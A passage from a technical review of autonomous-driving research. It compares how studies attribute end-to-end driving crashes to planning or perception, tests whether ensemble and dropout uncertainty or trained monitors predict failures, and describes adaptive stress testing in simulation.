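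The scores also give some evidence that the errors of UniAD's network were confident in the behavioural sense, meaning that the car hardly reacted. The network averaged 0.10 points in the head-on runs, and the 1.6% of runs without a crash account for 0.08 of those points. The crashes must therefore have happened at almost the full reference speed. The braking rule crashed every time but averaged 1.80 points, which means that it reduced the impact speed by about 45%.

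The collision-avoidance step helped overall, but in some runs it made the car steer into the other vehicle and accelerate just before impact. This happened because the step moves each point of the path away from predicted objects independently of the other points.

Poor rendering, rather than poor planning, could have caused the crashes, so Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD's detection on real and rendered images of the same drives. It scored 0.490 on the real images and 0.489 on the rendered ones. In the crash scenarios, UniAD detected the other vehicle at least 83% of the time at distances of 5 to 25 metres.

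### Replacing the planner

A braking rule is a very limited planner. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, replaced UniAD's planner with complete textbook planners and kept its perception frozen. The new planners' inputs are the objects UniAD detects, its forecasts of how those objects will move, its estimate of the drivable area, the vehicle's own motion and a command such as "left". They get neither a detailed map nor the simulator's true object positions. Like UniAD's planner, they send six path points, half a second apart, to the same controller.

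Look combined four methods of choosing where to drive with four methods of choosing when to be where, which gives sixteen planners. The best combination works as follows:

1. It divides the surroundings into a grid and blocks the cells that are off the road or occupied by standing objects.
2. It searches the grid for a path that the car can physically follow, given its turning circle. (This search is called hybrid A*.)
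3. It adjusts the steering and acceleration over the next three seconds, comparing the car's planned position at each moment with the forecast position of every other vehicle at that moment.
4. It repeats the third step from several starting guesses, one of which is to brake, and chooses the cheapest result without a collision.

The tests were run in HUGSIM, another simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and inserts other cars. Its score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average mark for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher, and the best reached 41.8.

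| Inserted car | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Gain (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 45.4 | 26.6 | 18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 30.3 | 12.5 | 17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing | 37.1 | 22.0 | 15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Same direction | 54.9 | 44.0 | 10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several types | 30.9 | 21.1 | 9.8 ± 5.4 |
| None | 67.4 | 59.3 | 8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steering at the vehicle | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

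In one scenario, a stationary car is 20 metres ahead. UniAD's planner drives on and hits it after four seconds, while the textbook planner passes it on the left. In scenarios of this kind, UniAD's planner hit the stationary car 39% of the time and the textbook planner 16% of the time.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. The best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of these (17%), also hit a car in 131, and did neither in the remaining 20.

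Look attributes the 31 crashes to UniAD's planner. This is reasonable, but "the same perception" means the same network, which may not detect the same objects in every run. Once the planners drive differently, the cameras record different scenes, and UniAD may detect an object in one run and miss it in another. The planners also receive the information in different forms, since UniAD's planner uses the network's internal features and the textbook planners use a finished list of objects.

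Lower speed alone does not explain why the textbook planner was safer. After one second it was driving at 2.2 metres per second on average, compared with 3.5 for UniAD's planner. But its gain was largest (14.6 points) in the scenarios where the two drove at nearly the same speed, and smallest (4.0 points) where it was much slower.

The textbook planner also had some crashes that UniAD's planner avoided. When another car steers at the vehicle, UniAD does not predict the turn, and both planners rely on the same wrong forecast. UniAD's planner drove faster and had sometimes already passed when the other car arrived, while the slower textbook planner was hit.

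*Look* tested the planners with only one end-to-end model, and a stronger learned planner might have lost fewer comparisons. Many of the scenarios are variants of the same base scenes, so the standard errors are probably too small. HUGSIM does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which may help a planner that swerves around obstacles.

Hu and colleagues tried something similar with VAD. They kept its network frozen, refined the path it planned, and rejected any refined path that came too close to another road user's forecast position. On 220 routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97. The drop is weaker evidence of planning errors because they also added a forward radar, which gave the vehicle new information.

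A collision count can be misleading because a vehicle that stops early may never reach the dangerous part of the route. On 36 of the routes, the full method had 10 collisions and completed 22 routes. Without the term that rewards progress, it had only 2 collisions but completed 15 routes.

### Checking what the detector had found

Sorting crashes by whether the model had detected the other vehicle beforehand takes less work than replacing a planner. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*. They ran DiffusionDrive, another camera-based end-to-end model, through the NeuroNCAP scenarios and recorded the detections its planner received.

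A detector may find a vehicle in one frame and lose it in the next, so the experiments used a threshold. The other vehicle counted as detected if the model detected it for at least half of the time it was 5 to 35 metres away, which is a recall of at least 0.5.

| Scenario | Detected, crash | Detected, no crash | Missed, crash | Missed, no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing vehicle | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
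| Head-on | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| From the side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All runs | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

The model crashed in 29.0% of all runs. It had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of those crashes, or 27.8% of all runs. A second model, SparseDrive, had detected the other vehicle in 95.8% of its crashes.

The 0.5 threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A vehicle that the model detects in six of ten frames counts as detected at a threshold of 0.5 but as missed at 0.7. When Seyam and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, the share fell from 97.8% to 89.3% for DiffusionDrive and from 97.0% to 92.5% for SparseDrive, so the result does not depend much on the exact threshold.

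The definition of "detected" matters more. When Ljungbergh and colleagues measured recall in NeuroNCAP, they counted the other vehicle as detected if any box overlapped it or had its centre within two metres of it. A vehicle could therefore count as detected even if the planner received a badly wrong speed or forecast for it. VAD, for example, detected 96% of head-on vehicles at 5 to 15 metres, but its forecast for three seconds later was close enough for only 65%. Under this method, a crash caused by a wrong forecast still counts as a planning error.

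Late detection can also be misclassified. Suppose a vehicle approaches at 20 metres per second, and the model first detects it at 20 metres and keeps detecting it. Recall between 35 and 5 metres is 0.5, so the vehicle counts as detected, although the model had only one second to react. This was probably uncommon, because DiffusionDrive's recall was already 0.84 beyond 15 metres.

The 95.9% is also less striking because DiffusionDrive detected the other vehicle in 93.1% of all runs. Most crashes were therefore bound to involve a detected vehicle. This figure shows that detection was rarely the problem in clear images of cars. The same method could give a very different result on night images, where a detector may miss more than half of the people.

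Seyam and colleagues' next experiment is better evidence of planning errors. They froze the perception part of each model and retrained only the planning part on a mix of ordinary driving and 50 simulated scenes designed to make that model crash. NeuroNCAP's official collision rate, which gives each type of scenario equal weight, fell from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive and from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive. The perception networks had not changed, so their output must already have been good enough for the planner to avoid about half of the original collisions.

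### Why 17% and 96% do not conflict

Look could attribute 17% of UniAD's crashes with cars to the planner, while Seyam and colleagues classify 96% of DiffusionDrive's crashes as planning failures. The studies used different models and simulators, but their criteria could produce a gap this large even for the same crashes. Look attributes a crash to the planner if another planner avoided it, while Seyam and colleagues do so if the model had detected the other vehicle.

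Suppose a model crashes 100 times and had detected the other vehicle in 96 of those crashes. A substitute planner avoids 17 of the 100, all among the 96. Both planners fail in the other 79 crashes where the vehicle was detected. In those crashes, the vehicle's estimated speed or forecast motion may have been wrong, the crash may have been unavoidable, or both planners may have been too weak.

Look's 17% is therefore roughly a lower limit on the planner's share, and a better substitute planner would probably raise it. The 96% is closer to an upper limit, because it includes crashes caused by bad speeds and forecasts. The retraining result of about half lies between them.

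Giving both planners the simulator's true object positions would help separate planning errors from sensing errors. If UniAD's planner still crashed, the cause could not be missed or misplaced objects. *Look* leaves this experiment to future work, but researchers have run a similar one with another learned planner.

### Changing one thing on a familiar route

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned models in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Researchers often train and test models on the same kinds of CARLA scenario, so a model can do well by memorising them.

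Fail2Drive contains 100 pairs of routes, about 220 metres long on average. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains only things familiar from CARLA and the other includes something new. For example, an animal rather than a pedestrian crosses the road, or a construction site lacks its warning sign. If a model completes the first route and fails the second, the change very probably caused the failure.

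On average, the success rate was 22.8% lower than on the familiar routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues also combine the success rate (S) with a driving score (D) by taking their harmonic mean, 2DS / (D + S). The table shows this mean for the four strongest learned models and a rule-based expert.

| Model | Information it receives | Familiar route | Changed route | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |
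| SimLingo | One camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
| Rule-based expert | True simulator data | 96.3 | 94.6 | 1.7% |

PlanT 2.0 is the most informative case because it receives the position of every object directly from the simulator. It can't miss or misplace an object, so its failures are planning errors. It was the best learned model on the familiar routes, but its combined score fell more than any other model's.

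Some of these experiments show that PlanT had learned something narrower than a general rule about obstacles. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from one construction site but left the large warning sign in the road, PlanT's score fell from 100 to 0. On another route, they placed a mailbox on the centreline, where it blocked nothing, and PlanT swerved widely around it. The mailbox stood roughly where a cone would stand in a CARLA construction scenario.

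The expert's small drop shows only that a vehicle with full information can complete the changed routes. It is not evidence that rule-based planners handle new situations better, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the expert's rules to cover these scenarios.

With the other models, the pair alone does not show whether sensing or planning failed, so one has to look at their detections. On a route completely blocked by vehicles, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in front of it but planned to drive at full speed and crashed. This is a planning error, and a confident one in the behavioural sense. On another route, an unfamiliar obstacle was clearly visible in the lidar data, but TransFuser++ produced no bounding box for it, which is a sensing error.

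A sensing error can be harmless. TransFuser++ often got the orientation of badly parked cars wrong, because cars in CARLA are normally all parked the same way, but it sometimes drove around them successfully.

The models did worst when the new situation required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road or following pedestrians walking in the lane. In these situations, the combined score of the four strongest models fell by 53.6% on average. It fell by only 7.2% when the models had to slow down or stop as usual, but for a reason that looked different. SimLingo crashed in 87% of the cases with pedestrians in the lane. It can also generate text describing its driving, which often described following a car or cyclist that did not exist.

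Slowing down was an unreliable sign of trouble in these tests. PlanT and SimLingo drove about 10% slower on average past things that required no reaction, such as a construction site beside the road. But PlanT's score fell by 69.5% when the road was completely blocked and it should have stopped.

For some kinds of scenario, the drop in score reflects more than the effect of novelty. A completely blocked road is paired with the same road with no obstacle at all, so the drop also includes the difference between an easy task and a harder one. A relative drop can also make a weak model look better than it is. Orion, another of the seven models, lost only 7.7%, but it had scored just 52.5 on the familiar routes.

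### What carries over to vehicles on the road

These figures can't be used to estimate how often a production vehicle makes planning errors. UniAD, VAD, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive were trained on nuScenes, whose 1,000 sequences of about 20 seconds each total less than six hours of driving. They use only cameras, while many production vehicles have more sensors and separate software that checks the planned path. Such checks can make a large difference, as UniAD's collision-avoidance step did with stationary vehicles.

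The experimenters also deliberately chose dangerous or unusual scenarios, so their results don't measure how often a vehicle would encounter one on the road.

The simulators leave out important parts of traffic. HUGSIM inserts only cars. NeuroNCAP's renderer cannot produce rain or moving pedestrians, and the vehicle it inserts follows a fixed path whatever the test vehicle does. Its images also become less realistic when another vehicle is very close, as happens just before a crash. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer directly to real roads, though they consider robustness in CARLA a necessary first step.

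The pattern does occur on real roads. When Motional's car stopped for a cyclist, its safety backup had responded to the cyclist, but its learned planner had not.

Developers could use the same methods on their own systems. Sorting crashes by detection requires a system that records detected objects, and swapping planners requires one that also records forecasts. Paired routes work even with a network that records neither, because the tester only needs to compare how it drives on the two routes.

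None of the three designs alone measures the confidence score a planner gives its chosen path. A planner may crash after giving that path a high score or after giving every path a low one, and the designs count both crashes the same way. DiffusionDrive scores several paths and follows the highest-scoring one, so researchers could compare its scores in the seconds before a crash with those in ordinary driving. If the scores dropped before most crashes, a monitor could use them as a warning.

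## Experiments on whether uncertainty predicts failure

A monitor can warn of a crash only if some signal in the driving system changes before the crash. Researchers have mostly looked for that signal in the policy's uncertainty. They have measured uncertainty in several ways and compared it with failures in simulators and on small model vehicles.

How well uncertainty predicts failure depends heavily on what a tester wants to know. It can help testers choose the better of two policies, or find the more dangerous test drives among thousands, and still give no warning before a particular crash.

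### Extracting uncertainty from a policy

Engineers often train neural networks with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. They normally turn dropout off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the network several times on the same scene. Each run uses a slightly different part of the network, so the resulting steering angles or paths differ a little.

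An ensemble uses several complete networks instead. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, trained networks of the same design on the same images, but from different random starting weights. With either method, the uncertainty about a scene x is the variance of the outputs:

u(x) = (1/K) × Σ (fₖ(x) − f̄(x))²

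Here K is the number of runs or networks, fₖ(x) is the output of the k-th one, and f̄(x) is the average output. Variance can be high even when nothing is wrong. For example, if half the networks would pass a stopped van and half would wait behind it, their paths are far apart, but both may be acceptable.

Some policies give a probability to each of a fixed set of actions. For these, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, compare two entropies:

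U = H(average of the K distributions) − average of H over the K distributions

The entropy H is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. Suppose there are two runs and two actions, braking and accelerating. If both runs give each action 50%, both terms are 1 bit and U is zero, because the runs give the same probabilities. If one run gives braking 100% and the other gives accelerating 100%, U is 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty. If both runs give accelerating 100%, U is zero again, whether or not accelerating is safe.

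Other methods are based on the scene rather than the decision. Some measure how far the network's internal features for a scene are from those of the nearest training scenes or the average training scene. *REDOUBT*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, trains a second network to estimate how probable a scene's features are, given the training data.

A monitor can measure reconstruction error without access to the driving policy. Stocco and Tonella describe such a monitor in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Engineers train the autoencoder on images of normal driving, so it should rebuild strange images badly. They might set the monitor to raise an alarm when the error is higher than it is for 95% of normal images.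 An autoencoder that compresses too little also rebuilds strange images well, so the monitor misses failures, while one that compresses too much rebuilds even normal images badly and causes false alarms.

Conformal methods use a model's past errors to bound its next one, and they work with any model, however bad. Suppose a tester has 999 recorded errors of a path forecast and wants a 95% bound. The tester sorts them and takes the 950th smallest, say 1.2 metres. If the next scene comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th among all the errors, so it has at least a 95% chance of being within 1.2 metres.

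Like a calibration score, the bound applies on average across scenes, so the errors above it could all occur in one kind of scene. It also fails when conditions change. Taylor and colleagues used the same reasoning to set a detection threshold on clear days, and at night their detector missed far more objects than intended.

### Why an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer

The variance formula shows exactly what an ensemble can't detect. If y is the right output, then:

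average squared error of the networks = (f̄(x) − y)² + u(x)

The second term is the disagreement between the networks. The first is the error they share, and u(x) contains no information about it.

Suppose a car should stop, but five networks plan speeds of 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 metres per second. Their average squared error is 100.02, of which the variance among their planned speeds accounts for 0.02. A monitor based on this variance would classify the decision as easy.

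Networks trained on the same data are likely to share errors. If the recordings contain no police officer waving traffic through a red light, none of the networks has learned to obey one, but all of them have learned from thousands of examples what to do at a junction. Even networks with different starting weights may learn to rely on the same wrong cue, such as the car's own previous action. Dropout has the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because its runs share most of their weights as well as their data.

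The networks in an ensemble are more likely to disagree where the training data do not determine the answer, because each network then generalizes differently. An ensemble can therefore be useful in strange scenes and still miss errors in scenes that only look ordinary.

### Early tests in simulation

In 2020, Filos and colleagues introduced robust imitative planning, which uses an ensemble to choose the path as well as to detect unfamiliar scenes. Each network in the ensemble scores every candidate path by how likely an expert would be to drive it. The most cautious version of the planner chooses the path whose lowest score is highest. If three networks score one path 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, it chooses the second. A variant requests help from an expert driver when the networks disagree too much.

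Filos and colleagues also built CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator with features missing from the training data, such as roundabouts. They claimed that their method could detect and recover from some of these shifts. The method can still choose a dangerous path if every network scores it highly, because it picks the path whose lowest score from any network is highest.

Grewal and colleagues tested how early such signals appear. They used recordings from a simple simulator in which a car drives alone around a track at 30 miles per hour, steered by a small neural network that had learned from human driving in sunshine. The recordings contained 265 failures, in which the car left the track. Some happened at night or in heavy rain, snow or fog, and others in milder bad weather. A third group happened in sunshine, after the researchers who made the recordings had deliberately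 put faults into the driving network.

The monitor raised an alarm when uncertainty was higher than in nearly all normal driving. Grewal and colleagues scored it with F3, which combines the precision P of the alarms with their recall R, here the share of failures that had an alarm:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

This formula gives much more weight to recall, because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. An ensemble of 50 networks scored 94% on average, and an ensemble of 5 scored 90%. Dropout reached 76% at best, about the same as an autoencoder's 75%.

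The average hides large differences. The table shows the share of failures that had no alarm three seconds beforehand.

| Monitor | Extreme weather or darkness | Moderate weather | Faulty network in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 0% | 30% | 19% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0% | 21% | 13% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 4% | 37% | 12% |
| Autoencoder | 11% | 38% | 59% |

The ensembles detected every failure in extreme conditions but missed up to 30% of those in moderate weather. A slight shift can make a car leave the road without making the networks disagree much. The ensemble of 50 gave an alarm every time one second before the failure, but at 30 miles per hour a car travels only 13 metres in that time.

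The autoencoder did worst with the faulty networks, missing 43% of their failures on average across the three warning times. This makes sense because the images showed a sunny track much like the one in its training data, and the fault lay in the steering network. Reconstruction error can reveal an unfamiliar image, but it contains no information about the steering decision.

Grewal and colleagues trained the ensembles separately and ran them on existing recordings, so the disagreement came from sound networks viewing the road from wherever another network had steered the car. This is encouraging for independent monitoring, but the result doesn't show how well a policy's own uncertainty would have predicted failures. The 94% is also somewhat optimistic, because they chose the best alarm level for each method after seeing the results.

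### Choosing between models

Developers often have more versions of a policy than they can test on the road, and would like to know from recordings alone which version would drive best. The usual open-loop scores predict this poorly. Dauner and colleagues found that their planners ranked differently in closed-loop tests than in open-loop ones.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, measured how poorly offline metrics predict driving performance. They made 82 variants of an end-to-end policy by changing the network's size, its sensors, the length of training and the amount of dropout while driving. Each variant drove 36 routes in CARLA, averaging about 1.5 kilometres. Its driving score was the share of the route it completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations.

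They then calculated how strongly various open-loop measures correlated with this score. One measure from a 2018 study sorts each action into three coarse groups, such as left, straight and right, and counts how often the policy and the expert fall into different groups. Its correlation was 0.22. Another measure counts an action as wrong if it differs from the expert's by more than 10% of the expert's value, and its correlation was 0.56. Both had looked better in the 2018 study, which used simpler towns and judged only whether the car completed its route.

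Aich and colleagues suspected that easy moments were swamping the rest, because most recorded driving is uneventful. They therefore weighted each error by the policy's uncertainty:

weighted error = average of (uᵢᵞ × errorᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the variance from dropout at recorded moment i, and the exponent γ sets how much the variance matters. With γ = 1, a moment with four times the variance counts four times as much. The final measure sums the weighted absolute and squared errors.

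The new measure's correlation with driving scores rose to 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure, and to 0.80 when an ensemble supplied the variance. Based on the squared correlations, the weakest measure accounts for about 5% of the variation in driving scores, the new one for 48%, and the new one with the ensemble for 64%.

This is a real improvement, but it may be smaller for a developer choosing between good candidates. The 82 variants included half-trained networks and networks with up to 30% of their units switched off while driving, and it is easier to tell a badly impaired policy from a good one than to rank two good ones. Many variants were also versions of the same network, so they provide less evidence than 82 independent networks would. If Aich and colleagues tuned the measure on these variants, the correlations are also somewhat too high.

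Another test used the uncertainty weights from a single model for all the variants. The correlation was 0.67 when the weights came from a model trained for 10 rounds and 0.73 when they came from one trained for 40. Each variant's own uncertainty was therefore not essential. The weights seem to work largely by picking out moments that are difficult for most of the variants.

Tests on small vehicles gave mixed results. Indoors, a robot vehicle dealt with traffic lights and with mechanical toys crossing its path, and the uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with every measure of driving. Outdoors, where a converted radio-controlled car drove around a pedestrian plaza, the weighted error best predicted whether the car completed its route, but the plain average error better predicted the driving score. Aich and colleagues leave tests on full-sized vehicles to future work.

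Under this weighting, a confident error, made with almost no variance, contributes almost nothing to the measure, however large the error is. If two policies drive alike except that one confidently turns into oncoming traffic, the measure could rank them as equals.

### Sorting test drives by uncertainty

In an October 2026 study, Marvi and colleagues asked whether one policy fails more often when it is less certain. They trained it by self-play, with copies of the policy driving up to 32 vehicles at once in a simulator. Half the vehicles earned a reward for raising their nearest neighbours' uncertainty, so the policy kept meeting situations where it was uncertain.

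After training, all the vehicles drove normally on 10,000 maps that the policy had not seen. This gave about 113,000 episodes, each following one vehicle. An episode counted as a failure if the vehicle collided, left the road or did not finish. Marvi and colleagues divided the episodes into ten equal groups by uncertainty. The failure rate rose from each group to the next, from 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth to 14.96% in the most uncertain.

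The policy's uncertainty is useful for deciding which episodes to review first. Its rates for the three kinds of failure add up to about 3.6%, and an episode from the most uncertain tenth is about four times as likely as a random one to contain a failure.

The least uncertain tenth contains about 11,300 episodes, of which about 114 (1.01%) are failures. A review of uncertain cases would miss these confident errors.

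A realistic review would miss many more. At an overall rate of 3.6%, there were roughly 4,000 failures, and the most uncertain tenth contained about 1,690 of them. An engineer who watched only that tenth would miss more than half. (The total is approximate, since one episode can involve more than one kind of failure.)

Some of the 114 low-uncertainty failures may not be errors by the vehicle that recorded them. A vehicle that drives sensibly still records a failure if another vehicle makes a mistake and hits it, and in that case its low uncertainty was justified. Sorting the 114 failures by fault would show how many were confident errors by the policy.

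Marvi and colleagues also used 1,000 training maps to fit a curve that converts uncertainty into a probability of failure, then compared its forecasts with what happened on the 10,000 new maps. The average gap was 1.4 percentage points (an expected calibration error of 0.014). This is larger than the whole failure rate in the least uncertain tenth, so the curve could be badly wrong there and still get this score.

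The new maps also resemble the old ones because both come from the same Waymo dataset. Marvi and colleagues tested how well the policy drove on two other datasets, but they report the link between uncertainty and failure only for the Waymo maps. The link could be weaker in unfamiliar traffic, where a monitor would be most useful.

The policy received the positions of other road users directly from the simulator, so its failures tell us about decisions rather than sensing.

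The results are weak evidence that training on uncertain situations leaves confident errors behind. The new policy reached its goal slightly more often than one trained with ordinary self-play, but collisions rose from 1.92% to 2.25% of episodes. Marvi and colleagues attribute the extra collisions to more active attempts to reach the goal. Comparing the two policies' uncertainty before their collisions would help determine whether confident errors explain the increase.

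### Overconfidence in end-to-end planners

*SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu et al., 2025) includes examples of confident errors in end-to-end planners. The planned path leaves the road, and the system's own map gives the area beyond the road edge a high probability of being drivable. Ryu and colleagues also report high calibration errors for such systems and argue that most of them treat perception output as fully reliable.

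Their remedy works on a map of the surroundings divided into small cells. For each cell, the network estimates the probability p that a car can drive there, allowing for noise and hidden areas. The cell's safety score is:

score = p × (1 − H) + 0.5 × H

H is the entropy of the two possibilities, drivable and not drivable, and lies between 0 and 1. An uncertain cell's score moves towards a neutral 0.5. Each candidate path gets the score of its lowest-scoring cell, and the planner favours paths with high scores.

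On a difficult set of recorded scenes, the overall driving score rose from 59.7 to 69.2 out of 100 when the planner used this map. With the same map but without uncertainty, the planner scored 66.6, so most of the gain came from having a map of drivable cells, and uncertainty added 2.6 points.

The method makes the planner avoid places where the network is uncertain, but it can do little about places where the network is confident and wrong. Under the formula, a cell with p = 0.7 has an entropy of 0.88, and its score falls to about 0.52. But if the network gives a cell beyond the kerb a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.08 and the score is still 0.95. Ryu and colleagues model the uncertainty that comes from sensor noise and poor visibility, and leave uncertainty from the model's own lack of knowledge to later work.

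### Catching each failure as it happens

A monitor in a moving vehicle has a harder task than one that sorts recordings, because it must react to nearly every dangerous decision while avoiding most false alarms.

The simplest monitor would use the probabilities that a planner already gives its candidate paths. Wang and colleagues tested this with four learned planners in the nuPlan simulator. They also trained a monitor to estimate whether a planned path would come too close to an obstacle, and combined its estimate with the planner's confidence. The table gives averages over the four planners for collisions that were the vehicle's fault. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen collision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case without one, so guessing scores 0.5.

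| Other traffic | Signal | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats recorded movements | Planner's own confidence | 0.60 | 83% |
| Repeats recorded movements | Trained monitor | 0.73 | 63% |
| Reacts to the vehicle | Planner's own confidence | 0.66 | 83% |
| Reacts to the vehicle | Trained monitor | 0.76 | 58% |

The planners' own confidence predicted collisions only a little better than guessing. The trained monitor was clearly better, but to catch 95% of collisions it had to flag more than half of the cases without one. Passengers would not accept a car that stopped that often. The monitor would be more useful for reviewing recordings, where it could remove about 40% of the harmless cases while missing 5% of the collisions.

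Detecting unfamiliar scenes was also difficult. Wang and colleagues sorted nuPlan's 73 types of scenario by frequency and treated the rarer half as unfamiliar. When they set their detector to accept 95% of familiar scenes as familiar, it also accepted 55% to 61% of the unfamiliar ones. Two older methods based on distance from the training data accepted about three quarters of the unfamiliar scenes.

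Farid, Veer and colleagues, in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, instead monitored forecasts of how other road users would move. A wrong forecast often does no harm, for example when a car expected to go straight turns away from the autonomous vehicle. So at each planning step, their monitor draws many possible futures from the forecast and calculates how dangerous or inconvenient each would be for the vehicle. It raises an alarm if what actually happens is worse than nearly all of them.

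The test used 2,568 short stretches of driving from 260 nuPlan scenarios. People had labelled 3.5% of the stretches, or about 90, as containing a harmful wrong forecast. At its best setting, the monitor missed 7.9% of these and raised false alarms in 8.4% of the others. Because harmful forecasts were rare, false alarms outnumbered correct ones, by about 208 to 83.

A developer has to choose the monitor's setting before knowing which forecasts will be harmful. Farid and colleagues derived a formula for this and used it with the aim of keeping misses below 5%, but the monitor missed 13.9%. The formula was correct, but it applied to events in the worst 5% of predicted costs, and the people who labelled the data counted a broader range of events as harmful. The best setting corresponded to roughly the worst 35%.

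This monitor can catch a confident error because it checks a forecast against what happens next, however certain the forecast was. It can raise the alarm only after the other road user has begun to do something unexpected, so the vehicle may have little time to react. It also relies on perception to detect what happened, so it can't warn about a pedestrian that the sensors missed.

Wang and colleagues combine their two checks into a rule that classifies a decision as safe if the scene is familiar and the estimated risk is low, and as unsafe otherwise. Together the checks caught 90.5% of the cases that Wang and colleagues classed as potentially unsafe, a class that includes unfamiliar scenes in which the planner drove well. But if a policy gets left turns wrong only when the sun is low and a white van is approaching, and neither check detects that combination, the rule classifies the turn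 as safe.

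## Searching for failures in simulation

Testers can create dangerous situations in a simulator rather than wait for them to arise on the road, as they must with a monitor. They use simulators to find failures, so that engineers can study and fix them, and to estimate how often failures would happen in real traffic. These aims need different methods. A search designed to cause crashes might succeed in half its runs, but this share depends mostly on how aggressive the search is. The same policy could crash once in a thousand miles on the road or once in a billion, so the share can't be used to estimate its crash rate in real traffic.

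### Letting an algorithm control the traffic

The simplest way to find a failure is to run the simulator with ordinary random traffic until the vehicle crashes. But dangerous events are as rare in realistic simulated traffic as on the road, so this takes an enormous number of runs. In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm controls the traffic and learns from each run how to cause a crash. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the aim as an optimisation problem:

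maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E

Each s is a state of the simulated world, each a is a choice the algorithm makes about the traffic, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. The algorithm looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Each time step works as follows:

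1. The algorithm chooses how each pedestrian accelerates and how much error to add to the car's measurements of their positions and speeds.
2. The simulator moves the pedestrians, and the car's tracker smooths the measurements.
3. The driving software reacts, and the simulator moves the car.
4. The algorithm receives a penalty of log(1 + M), where M measures how unusual its choices were.

M measures how many standard deviations a choice is from a pedestrian who keeps a steady course and a sensor that makes no error. The penalty is about 1.1 for a choice two standard deviations away and about 1.8 for one five away. A collision ends the run with no further penalty. A run without a collision receives a penalty of 10,000, plus 1,000 times the remaining distance between car and pedestrian, so the algorithm first learns to make the two collide and then to do so more plausibly.

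The driving software was a simple rule-based model that aimed for 25 miles per hour and ignored anyone not yet in the road. The algorithm found collisions by exploiting this weakness. Koren and colleagues already knew about it, so their experiment shows that the search can exploit a known flaw but not that it would find one nobody suspected.

The algorithm controls both the pedestrians and the sensor errors, so the crashes it finds can come from faulty sensing or from poor driving decisions. Testers could distinguish the two by replaying the same pedestrian movements with the sensor errors set to zero. If the car still crashes, the sensor errors were not necessary for the crash.

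### Which failures are worth finding

A collision in simulation is useful to an engineer only if a better policy could have avoided it. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that basic adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures and to rediscover the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a larger and more varied set of failures.

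Another way to find avoidable failures is to compare two systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a differential version of the method, which looks for events that make one system fail but not the other. If the other system drives safely through the same events, the failure was avoidable. After retraining a policy, an engineer could use this to look for errors that the previous version did not make. It would not find errors that both versions share.

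The failure rate can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. Suppose the most likely crash has a probability of one in 100 million per encounter, and 1,000 other kinds of crash each have a probability of one in a billion. The total probability of a crash is then about one in a million per encounter, a hundred times the probability of the crash that the search finds.

### Attacking a copy of the planner

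These searches need many runs, which is expensive if the policy drives from camera images. Seyam and colleagues used a generative video model that takes about 1.4 GPU-hours to render 5.4 seconds of driving for six cameras. They estimate that a search with the real planner would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours to produce 50 scenes. Their method took about 30, plus 70 to render the finished scenes:

1. They copied the part of the network that plans and froze its weights.
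2. They trained a small adapter to supply this copy with the features it normally gets from perception. The adapter works from the true positions of the road users, so nothing has to be rendered.
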